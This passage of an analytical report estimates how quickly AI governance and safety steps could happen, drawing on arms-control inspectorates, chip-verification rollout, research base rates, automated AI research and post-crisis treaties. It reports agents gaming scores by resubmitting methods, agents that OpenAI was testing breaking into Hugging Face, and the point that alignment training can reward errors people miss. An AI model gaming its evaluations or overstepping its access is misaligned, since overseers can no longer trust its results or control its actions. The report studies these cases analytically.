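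Two months is therefore a precedent for reorganising people who already know the work. NASA's later growth is better evidence of how fast a government can expand an agency when money is plentiful. Its own staff rose from about 10,000 in 1960 to about 36,000 in 1966, or 24% a year, and most of the work went to outside contractors. The IAEA's staff never grew nearly that fast for as long. NASA's rate is an upper limit for an international agency, because such an agency needs contributions from many governments and usually has to recruit from many countries.

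### AI bodies on the same scale

Governments have set up several AI bodies since 2023. Most started quickly, but their tasks require little or no power over anyone.

| Body | Founded | People | First completed task | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | over 100 technical staff by 2025 | test results for five models, May 2024 | none to demand access to models |
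| International network of AI institutes | May 2024 | drawn from its members | joint test of a model, November 2024 | none |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | over 125 by 2025 | code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, July 2025 | can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can issue fines |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts | first report due by July 2026 | none, advice only |

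The British institute published its first results about six months after it was founded. Like NASA, it had a predecessor, a government taskforce that had been hiring researchers since mid-2023. It tests models before and after release with the developers' consent. The IAEA also relied on consent in 1959, when Japan volunteered its reactor, but the British institute does not inspect other countries.

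Governments announced the international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. By then, some members had already run a joint test. The network could move this fast because its members' own staff did the work. For the UN scientific panel on AI, the General Assembly took almost six months after the founding resolution just to appoint the experts.

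The EU AI Office is the only one of the four backed by legal powers, which took effect in stages. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply a year later, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers began a year after that. The office's decisions could therefore first lead to a fine about two and a half years after it was founded.

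The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, have taken longer. They were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. The EU has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards for companies were late, and many member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. For job-applicant software, the wait between the law's entry into force and the date the duties apply has grown from 24 months to 40. A roadmap that assumed the duties applied as soon as the law entered into force would have been wrong by more than three years.

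None of these bodies inspects anything against a government's will, and none has yet verified an agreement between rivals. The six months the British institute took are a fair precedent for a national testing laboratory, but an AI inspectorate should be compared with the three arms control bodies. Even the fastest of those took about three years from when its first staff started work to its first certified station.

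### What inspectors of an AI agreement would have to check

An AI inspectorate would also need some instruments that do not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent survey, examines how rival states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and divides the problem into checking that a country's declared computing follows the rules and checking that the country has no large undeclared computing.

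For the second part, inspectors have to know where the chips are. *Chip accounting* would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If a country has secretly moved 1% of its chips, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95. For the same chance of detecting that 0.1% have been moved, the inspector has to check about 3,000. In a stock of four million chips, 0.1% is 4,000, which is enough for the kind of work the rules are meant to cover. The method also depends on a complete register of the chips that factories have made.

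Inspectors at a declared data centre could repeat random parts of a training run on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also attach devices to the cables between chips to record samples of the traffic, or measure power use to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it. A determined cheat might forge the records, and how to detect such forgeries is still a research problem.

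The third possibility is to build the check into the chip, which could sign a certificate of every program it runs or stop working without a licence. This would give the most exact information, but it requires chips that their owners cannot tamper with. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture.

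Baker and colleagues' assessment of readiness can be summarised as follows.

| Method | In its favour | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | simple, with precedents; whistleblower programmes could start now | evidence that they would expose a well-kept secret |
| Devices on the cables between chips | could be added to existing chips | suitable devices, software to interpret the data, trusted computers |
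| Power meters and other sensors | could be added to existing chips | ways to detect forged records, tamper-proof enclosures |
| Functions inside the chip | most exact; a limited version of the certificates exists | secure designs, adoption by manufacturers, perhaps replacement of old chips |

National intelligence agencies would provide a further check, but other countries would find their reports hard to confirm. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually have all of these methods if research progresses substantially. Until then, they think the technical methods could probably be circumvented. A backcast should therefore treat most of the technical methods as being in the formative phase. Growth rates from the test ban network apply only once there is a device worth installing, because seismometers were already a mature technology when construction of that network began.

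Governments may not have to wait for the devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that much of the best verification technology is not ready, but argue that governments can often use physical inspections of data centres and other kinds of access instead. Both work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous.

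Their argument is technically sound, since a person in the building can check things that a remote sensor cannot. But relying on inspectors replaces a technical delay with the political one that held up the IAEA. Governments in 1961 insisted on advance notice and fixed routes largely because they feared industrial and military espionage, and companies guarding the code and data of a leading AI model have similar reasons to restrict inspections. The IAEA also spent its first years on research reactors. An AI regime that began similarly, with a few volunteered data centres, might become operational fairly soon, but it would not be checking the data centres that matter most.

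### How quickly new chips could replace old ones

A pathway that relies on functions inside the chip also has to allow for the time that equipped chips take to spread. Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip carries the mechanism, nobody retires an old one, and the total stock grows by a fraction g each year. After t years the stock is (1 + g)^t times its original size. The old chips are still the original stock, so the equipped share is

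1 − (1 + g)^(−t)

If the stock doubles every year, g is 1, and the equipped share after two years is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The table compares this with slower and faster growth.

| Years after the change | Stock grows by 25% a year | Stock doubles every year | Stock grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 49% | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 67% | 97% | 99.7% |

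The last column uses an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful. If computing power kept growing at this rate, nine-tenths of it would come from chips with the mechanism within two years, far faster than any energy technology has spread.

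That speed depends on every manufacturer taking part. If only 80% of new chips carry the mechanism, the share after two years of doubling is 60% instead of 75%, and it can never exceed 80%. The speed also depends on growth continuing at the same rate. If growth slowed to 25% a year, perhaps because of the agreement the mechanism is meant to verify, reaching 75% would take more than six years.

A high share of chips with the mechanism can also be misleading, because the number without it matters more for detecting a secret project. In this calculation that number never falls, since every old chip still works. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. One per cent of those is about 40,000, many more than the few thousand that count as large-scale use.

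If designing a secure mechanism takes three years while the stock of chips doubles annually, there will be eight times as many unequipped chips when the mechanism is ready as there are now. Governments could try to buy them back. By Baker and colleagues' estimate, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is more than 800 times the test ban commission's yearly budget. Otherwise, inspectors would have to track the old chips, or attach external devices to them, until the owners showed they had destroyed them.

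## How long research breakthroughs take

Some pathways depend on inventions that don't exist yet, such as a tamper-proof chip or a reliable way to control AI systems much more capable than people. Past rates are a weaker guide to these steps than to building wind farms or negotiating treaties. The goal is often vague. Cancer, for example, is hundreds of diseases, so researchers could cure many of them without finding "a cure for cancer". People also remember solved problems better than abandoned ones, which makes research look quicker than it is. Elapsed years also don't measure how many people were working on the problem, which could be five or five thousand.

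### Engineering and open-ended search

The table compares some well-known target dates with what happened.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Material for an atomic bomb | end of 1943 (British committee, 1941) | first bomb test in July 1945 |
| People on the moon | before 1970 (President Kennedy, 1961) | landing in July 1969 |
| Controlled fusion energy | about 1975 (the physicist Homi Bhabha, 1955) | still no power station |
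| Fusion demonstration plant | around 2000 (American law, 1980) | none built |
| End of suffering and death from cancer | 2015 (head of the US National Cancer Institute, 2003) | nearly 600,000 American deaths that year |

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme started from principles scientists already understood. Physicists had known since the winter of 1938–1939 that uranium nuclei can split, and by May 1961 rockets had carried people into space. Most of the remaining work was engineering, which money can speed up. The United States simultaneously built several kinds of plant for making bomb fuel because nobody knew which would work best. Even so, the first atomic bomb came about a year and a half after the date the British had estimated, and in 1944 its designers had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb.

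Developing a technology may take decades even after scientists understand the principle behind it, as fusion power has. By 1955, physicists knew that fusion powers the sun and had set off hydrogen bombs, but they did not know how to confine a hot enough gas for long enough to run a power station. In December 2022, an American laboratory became the first to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

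Before using Apollo as a precedent, a planner should ask whether anyone has demonstrated the hardest part of the planned project on a small scale. If nobody has, extra money pays for more attempts, but planners still can't predict when one will succeed.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics provides unusually clean data, because a conjecture states exactly what somebody has to prove or disprove. The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that the share of conjectures still open halves about every 117 years, based on the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which also counts the problems that are still open.

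A half-life of 117 years gives an open conjecture a 1 − 2^(−1/117) chance of being solved in any given year, or about 1 in 170. The chance is about 3% within five years and 11% within twenty. Because the times to solution are close to exponentially distributed, a conjecture open for a century has about the same chance of being solved next year as a new one.

Bergal warns of biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes the typical wait look too short. But a conjecture may also be famous because it is unusually hard, which makes the wait look too long. Few conjectures are old enough to provide evidence about waits of several centuries.

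### Estimating the chance of success from years of failure

Most research goals have no such dataset. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a method for turning a rough first guess and a record of failure into a probability. Davidson developed it to estimate when AI might match people at virtually any mental task, but it can be applied to other research goals.

He starts from a rule by the mathematician Laplace. If an event has never happened in n attempts, the rule puts its chance on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). Before the first attempt, this gives a chance of 50%, which is absurd for an ambitious project. A new research field would have a 91% chance of reaching its goal within ten years. Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-year probability p, chosen from the record of similar projects. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

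1/(n + 1/p)

Suppose p is 1/50 and researchers have failed for 10 years. The chance for the next year is 1/60, then 1/61 if that year fails too, and so on. The chance of failing five more times is

59/60 × 60/61 × 61/62 × 62/63 × 63/64 = 59/64

so the chance of success within five years is 1 − 59/64, or 7.8%. In general, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(1/p + n + m − 1).

The result depends mostly on p, which is also the hardest input to justify. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals that researchers achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he treats 1/50 as an optimistic value for an ambitious goal that a serious scientific field is pursuing, and 1/300 as a conservative one. With one success assumed in the starting guess, as here, a p of 1/50 means an even chance of success within 49 years.

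Ten years of failure also lower the estimated chance of success less if the goal looked hard from the start. An initial estimate of 1/2 per year falls to 1/12, but an estimate of 1/300 falls only to 1/310. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that a very hard problem is harder than people thought.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson also uses growth in research effort in place of calendar years. In this version, each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on a problem has the same chance of producing the breakthrough, so the thousandth researcher-year adds less to the chance of success than the tenth.

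He sets the scale so that a field whose total effort grows by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, gets the same answer as it would using calendar years. In a faster-growing field, each year counts as ln(1 + growth)/ln(1.043) ordinary years. At 11% growth, that is about 2.5, so ten years of failure count as 25, and the next five count as 12.

The table shows the chance of success within five years, after ten years of failure.

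| First-year probability p | Effort grows 4.3% a year | 11% a year | 21% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 4.4% | 9.1% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Rapid growth in effort raises the chance of reaching a goal two- to fourfold for all but the easiest goals. Varying p between 1/50 and 1/1000 changes that chance by a factor of 9 to 16.

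Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out how close researchers already are to a breakthrough, which many people consider the most important evidence. It also assumes that each year is an independent attempt with a constant, unknown chance of success, whereas most inventions require several steps. He compared it with a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order. The two models gave similar yearly chances after a few decades, but the step model gave much lower ones in the early years. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for a young field that still has several discoveries to make.

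### Deadlines in AI safety

The best-known deadline in AI safety comes from *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which OpenAI announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. This meant getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, gave the target date as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

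OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and wrote that the task needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs", which makes fusion a closer comparison than Apollo. Assuming no earlier years of failure, Davidson's formula gives a 7.5% chance of success within four years if p, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/50, and a 1.3% chance if p is 1/300.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both its leaders left. It had lasted about ten months, too short a time to test these odds. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received this. In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute still described the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved.

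A research pathway can fail because work on it stops. Davidson's formula assumes that serious work continues, so a planner who uses it should separately estimate the chance that the funder keeps paying.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, set the narrower goal of having tools by 2027 that can examine the inside of an AI model and reliably detect most of its problems. The deadline has not yet passed, and judging the outcome will require some agreement on what counts as "most problems".

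### Whether AI makes past rates obsolete

All the rates so far come from research by people. If AI systems now do much of the work, the next decade could bring many more breakthroughs than the last one.

Mathematics gives this argument its most striking examples. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), they included solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for his open questions. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions a problem that had been open for 87 years before AI helped to settle it. Much of the earlier AI help with Erdős's problems had been a kind of literature search, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

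These successes are hard to turn into a rate because few people report the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If each of 1,000 open problems had the 1-in-170 yearly chance of being solved that was found for conjectures, mathematicians would solve about six a year without AI. A system that tries all 1,000 will also solve the easiest first, but a pathway usually needs the answer to one particular problem.

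Evidence from AI safety itself is more systematic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) look for ways to correct ten faults in small AI models. The faults included sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving harmful answers to disguised requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

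For every fault, the best method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents found a better method for all seven, in 6.4 hours on average.

The contest favoured the agents because they could learn from each score, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

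Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a task without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for experiments to produce its own paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the results and clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

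The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second company's model repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues published one paper's records so that others can check the verdict.

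In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result from a task that does have a clear score. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A clear score is evidently not enough when the task requires a new idea, although this test has so far compared models with only one human invention.

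### A doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up research across the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company must see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

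METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it reported that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours reports that METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

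Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This supersedes the earlier view that no sustained doubling had occurred, but the finding is uncertain. The low end of METR's range is well short of a doubling, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. The estimate also covers tasks that are easy to measure. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR's researchers noted that AI could not yet contribute substantially to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

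OpenAI's figures also show uneven progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) adds OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, not only from better models. OpenAI's safety monitoring staff credited people with every main idea they named for the two latest models.

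Faster work also doesn't shorten a project in proportion. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor a, the project takes

(1 − s) + s/a

of its former time. Suppose thinking and programming take up 60% of a project and AI makes them ten times faster, while the other 40% is waiting for experiments. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06, or 46% of its former time. Even infinitely fast thinking could not bring it below 40%. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes the same point about the Manhattan Project: physicists who thought twice as fast would not have had a bomb in half the time. He infers that AI must have sped up the research work at Anthropic by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress.

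If the pace of research truly doubled, so that the next five years brought as much progress as ten used to, Davidson's formula would raise the chance of a breakthrough in the earlier example from 7.8% to 1 − 59/69, or 14.5%. A tenfold speed-up would raise it to 1 − 59/109, or 46%. With a p of 1/300, the same speed-ups give 3% and 14%. The acceleration measured so far is therefore a good reason to raise an estimate based on past research, but not to discard it. A planner should also check that the acceleration applies to the problem at hand, since a company can improve its models faster without getting better at controlling them.

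### Answers that are easy to check

AI helps most when it can try something, learn quickly whether it worked and try again. Mathematical proofs allow this because a person or a program can check each step. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks *crisp* in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. *Fuzzy* tasks have no clear standard of success, and for some of them human judgement is systematically wrong. Safety research includes both kinds and many problems in between.

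| Question | How researchers can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Is a proof about an algorithm correct? | go through it step by step |
| Does a new training method make a model less sycophantic? | use hidden test questions, with results in hours |
| Does the model still behave well during days of independent work? | run many long and expensive trials |
| Would a far more capable model be safe if it had the power to do serious harm? | no safe direct test, so experts have to judge indirect evidence |

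The faults that Chen and colleagues studied belong in the second row. Even these needed careful checking, because when the agents optimised the score on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The researchers also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

OpenAI's four-year goal belongs in the last row. OpenAI defined a solution as including evidence and arguments that convince experts in machine learning and safety. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts could be convinced and still be wrong, even if the AIs doing the research are not deliberately deceiving them. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in AI safety, releasing a dangerous system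 could be what exposes them.

Adding studies may not help much if they share a weakness. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all reach the wrong conclusion when it is, that chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

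Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Researchers could train AI on tasks they can check and test whether its good judgement carries over to tasks they can't, or they could divide a fuzzy question into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready, and with the second, someone would still have to combine the parts.

The pace of testing can limit the pace of research. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues could try a new method after half an hour of training and a round of scoring. But if a fault appears only after a week of independent work, a researcher who needs each result before planning the next trial gets 52 attempts a year, however fast the AI thinks.

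## Whether crises make change faster

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so their output doubled every year on average. Defenders of an ambitious pathway can cite cases like this to argue that ordinary rates are the wrong comparison. Past speeds partly reflect how much people wanted change, and a war, an accident or an epidemic can alter that within days. A government may then take steps it could have taken all along.

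This argument helps a planner only if it comes with numerical estimates of how much faster a given kind of step goes after a shock and how likely a suitable shock is.

### Hydrogen at wartime speed

Climate researchers have tested the argument on green hydrogen, a fuel made by splitting water with renewable electricity. Electrolysers, the machines that split the water, had a worldwide capacity of 0.6 gigawatts in 2021. Scenarios that reach net-zero emissions require 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050.

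*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) compares two classes of past growth. The conventional class consists of wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, when they grew fastest in percentage terms. The emergency class has 11 members, most of them outside the energy sector. It includes American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones.

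For each class, the researchers drew 10,000 combinations of a starting capacity in 2023 and a yearly growth rate, then projected an S-curve from each. The curve's ceiling rose over time with government targets and announced projects, because hydrogen has no ready market like the one the electricity grid provided for wind and solar power.

The table shows the results. The ranges cover the middle half of outcomes, "probably" means a chance of at least 75%, and final energy is the energy delivered to users.

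| | Growth like wind and solar | Emergency growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average early growth | 50% a year in the EU, 39% worldwide | 126% a year |
| Chance that the EU has 100 gigawatts in 2030 | 0.2% | 49% |
| Share of the EU's final energy in 2030 | probably below 1% | 0.8–4.5% |
| Share of the world's final energy in 2030 | probably below 0.2% | 0.3–2.1% |
| Share of the EU's final energy in 2040 | 3.2–11.2% | 11.7–12.9% |
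| Share of the world's final energy in 2040 | 0.7–3.3% | 6.6–7.8% |

The 100 gigawatts are the EU's target. From the average starting capacity of 0.92 gigawatts in 2023, growth of 50% a year gives about 16 gigawatts in 2030. Reaching 100 gigawatts by then would require growth of about 95% a year. In an article for Carbon Brief, the researchers note that growth of 100% a year has no precedent among energy technologies.

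The choice of class therefore changes the target from nearly impossible to about as likely as not. But the emergency class oddly includes smartphones, which spread without any emergency because people wanted to buy them. Only American wartime production grew by more than 100% a year, so the class's average of 126% exceeds the rate of every peacetime member. The researchers left out COVID-19 vaccinations, which grew far faster still, because they considered them too different from hydrogen. The sample also has survivorship bias, since all 11 members succeeded.

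War production also had a single buyer who paid whatever was necessary. The United States stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and converted the factories to weapons production, and military spending peaked at more than a third of the economy. A hydrogen industry, by contrast, needs to find users and pipelines at the same time as producers.

Odenweller and colleagues think emergency growth would require governments to create or even guarantee revenue for hydrogen projects, by sharing costs or investing directly. Governments would also have to coordinate supply, demand and infrastructure, partly across borders. Because this might fail, the researchers advise governments to keep developing alternatives, such as running more processes directly on electricity. Even at emergency rates, the world has only an 18% chance of reaching 850 gigawatts by 2030, the level in the International Energy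 Agency's net-zero scenario.

A crisis can change a target long before it changes what gets built. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU wanted to replace Russian gas and raised its 2030 hydrogen target two-and-a-half-fold within months. Construction did not keep pace. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) reports that developers completed fewer electrolysers in 2022 and 2023 than they had announced. This was not a full test of emergency growth, because in 2022 the EU had yet to work out several of the subsidies it planned.

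### From shock to agreement

International agreements can be compared in a similar way, using months instead of growth rates. The months in the table start from the end of the Cuban missile crisis on 28 October 1962, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, and the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020.

| Shock | Agreement | Months until agreed | Months until in force | What it obliges states to do |
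|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 8 | 8 (working after 10) | keep their end of the line working and pass on messages promptly |
| Cuban missile crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 | 11 | stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
| Chernobyl | Convention on early notification | 5 | 6 | report accidents that could spread radiation across borders |
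| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 98 | 126 | meet general safety duties and report to other members |
| COVID-19 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | 64 | not in force | prepare for pandemics and, once an annex is settled, share pathogens and vaccines |

Two of these shocks led to binding agreements within a year, far faster than treaties ordinarily take. In both cases, much of the work predated the shock. Before the missile crisis, the United States had proposed better emergency communications in disarmament talks, and the test ban had been under negotiation since 1958. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, and experts drafted the notification convention in four weeks in the summer of 1986.

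The fast agreements also required little of governments. A hotline costs almost nothing and limits no weapon. The notification convention obliges a government to tell its neighbours and the IAEA about an accident, which the Soviet Union had failed to do for two days after Chernobyl. It does not require governments to make reactors safer, and it lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States took eight years to agree on a convention about the safety of power stations, which relies on members reviewing each other's reports. None of these agreements provides for inspections without the host country's consent.

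COVID-19 gives the sharpest contrast, because the same shock produced a very fast result and a very slow one. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain approved the first vaccine to pass a large-scale trial on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. Researchers had already worked for years on related coronaviruses and on the technique behind the first vaccines, and governments paid for factories and doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A company could also proceed without every other company or country agreeing.

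The treaty needed that consent. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, and according to the WHO they adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They left out the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

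Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries fear that nobody could then make those users provide the vaccines and treatments in return.

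By September 2026, the urgency had gone. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported after that month's talks that delegates saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Another round ended on 13 November without a text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new goal. If governments meet it, they will finish the annex more than seven years after the emergency began, with ratification still to follow.

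### Shocks that led to little

A list of famous agreements leaves out the shocks after which governments agreed on little. The atomic bombings of 1945 led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, states produced voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which later proved useful, but no binding agreement.

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. A few months earlier, the American government had rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The attacks did not revive the agreement, and a conference that December broke up over an American proposal to end the negotiations.

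The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 is the closest comparison for Chernobyl. It involved the same industry and agency, and states only had to amend an existing convention. Switzerland proposed stricter design rules that would also have guided improvements to old reactors. The United States and Russia, among others, objected to reopening the convention. In February 2015, 47 months after the disaster, its members settled for a non-binding declaration. Rules about old reactors would have cost their owners a great deal, whereas the notification duty of 1986 had cost almost nothing.

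Two of these seven shocks (29%) led to a binding international agreement that was in force within a year. The share among all shocks is probably lower, because few people remember the accidents and attacks that changed nothing.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The table counts days from the disclosure.

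| Date | Event | Days | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce a bill on shutting down AI systems | 2 | none unless it passes |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | 28 | the company's own decision |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | 66 | no binding limits on AI |
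| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | 70 | voluntary |
| 16 November | The United States restricts renting of advanced chips abroad | 118 | binding, but aimed at Chinese access to chips |
| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi agree that people should be involved in military decisions | 121 | spoken only |

The parties who could act alone moved first. OpenAI could stop its own training without anyone's agreement, and it announced a broader pause in late September after further incidents. Legislators can also introduce a bill within days, though writing one that quickly has drawbacks.

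Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill of 23 July, which would make developers report serious incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because that attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

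In late November the bill was still in committee. If Congress passed it by the end of December, the department would have 90 days to issue rules, which would come more than eight months after the disclosure.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. It grew out of a draft published in June, before the attack. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of the bill's two main authors was rewriting it and that the other had not agreed to the changes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models.

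The politics did change. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. These results may speed up legislation in 2027, but they are weaker evidence of support for safety rules than they appear, because many voters object to data centres for local reasons such as noise.

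The United States and China have so far mostly agreed to talk. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue and the incident channel in September. The channel could help if, for instance, one country's agents broke into the other's power grid and the first country's leaders had to show that they had not ordered an attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that the channel's value depends on how the governments define an incident and who answers at each end.

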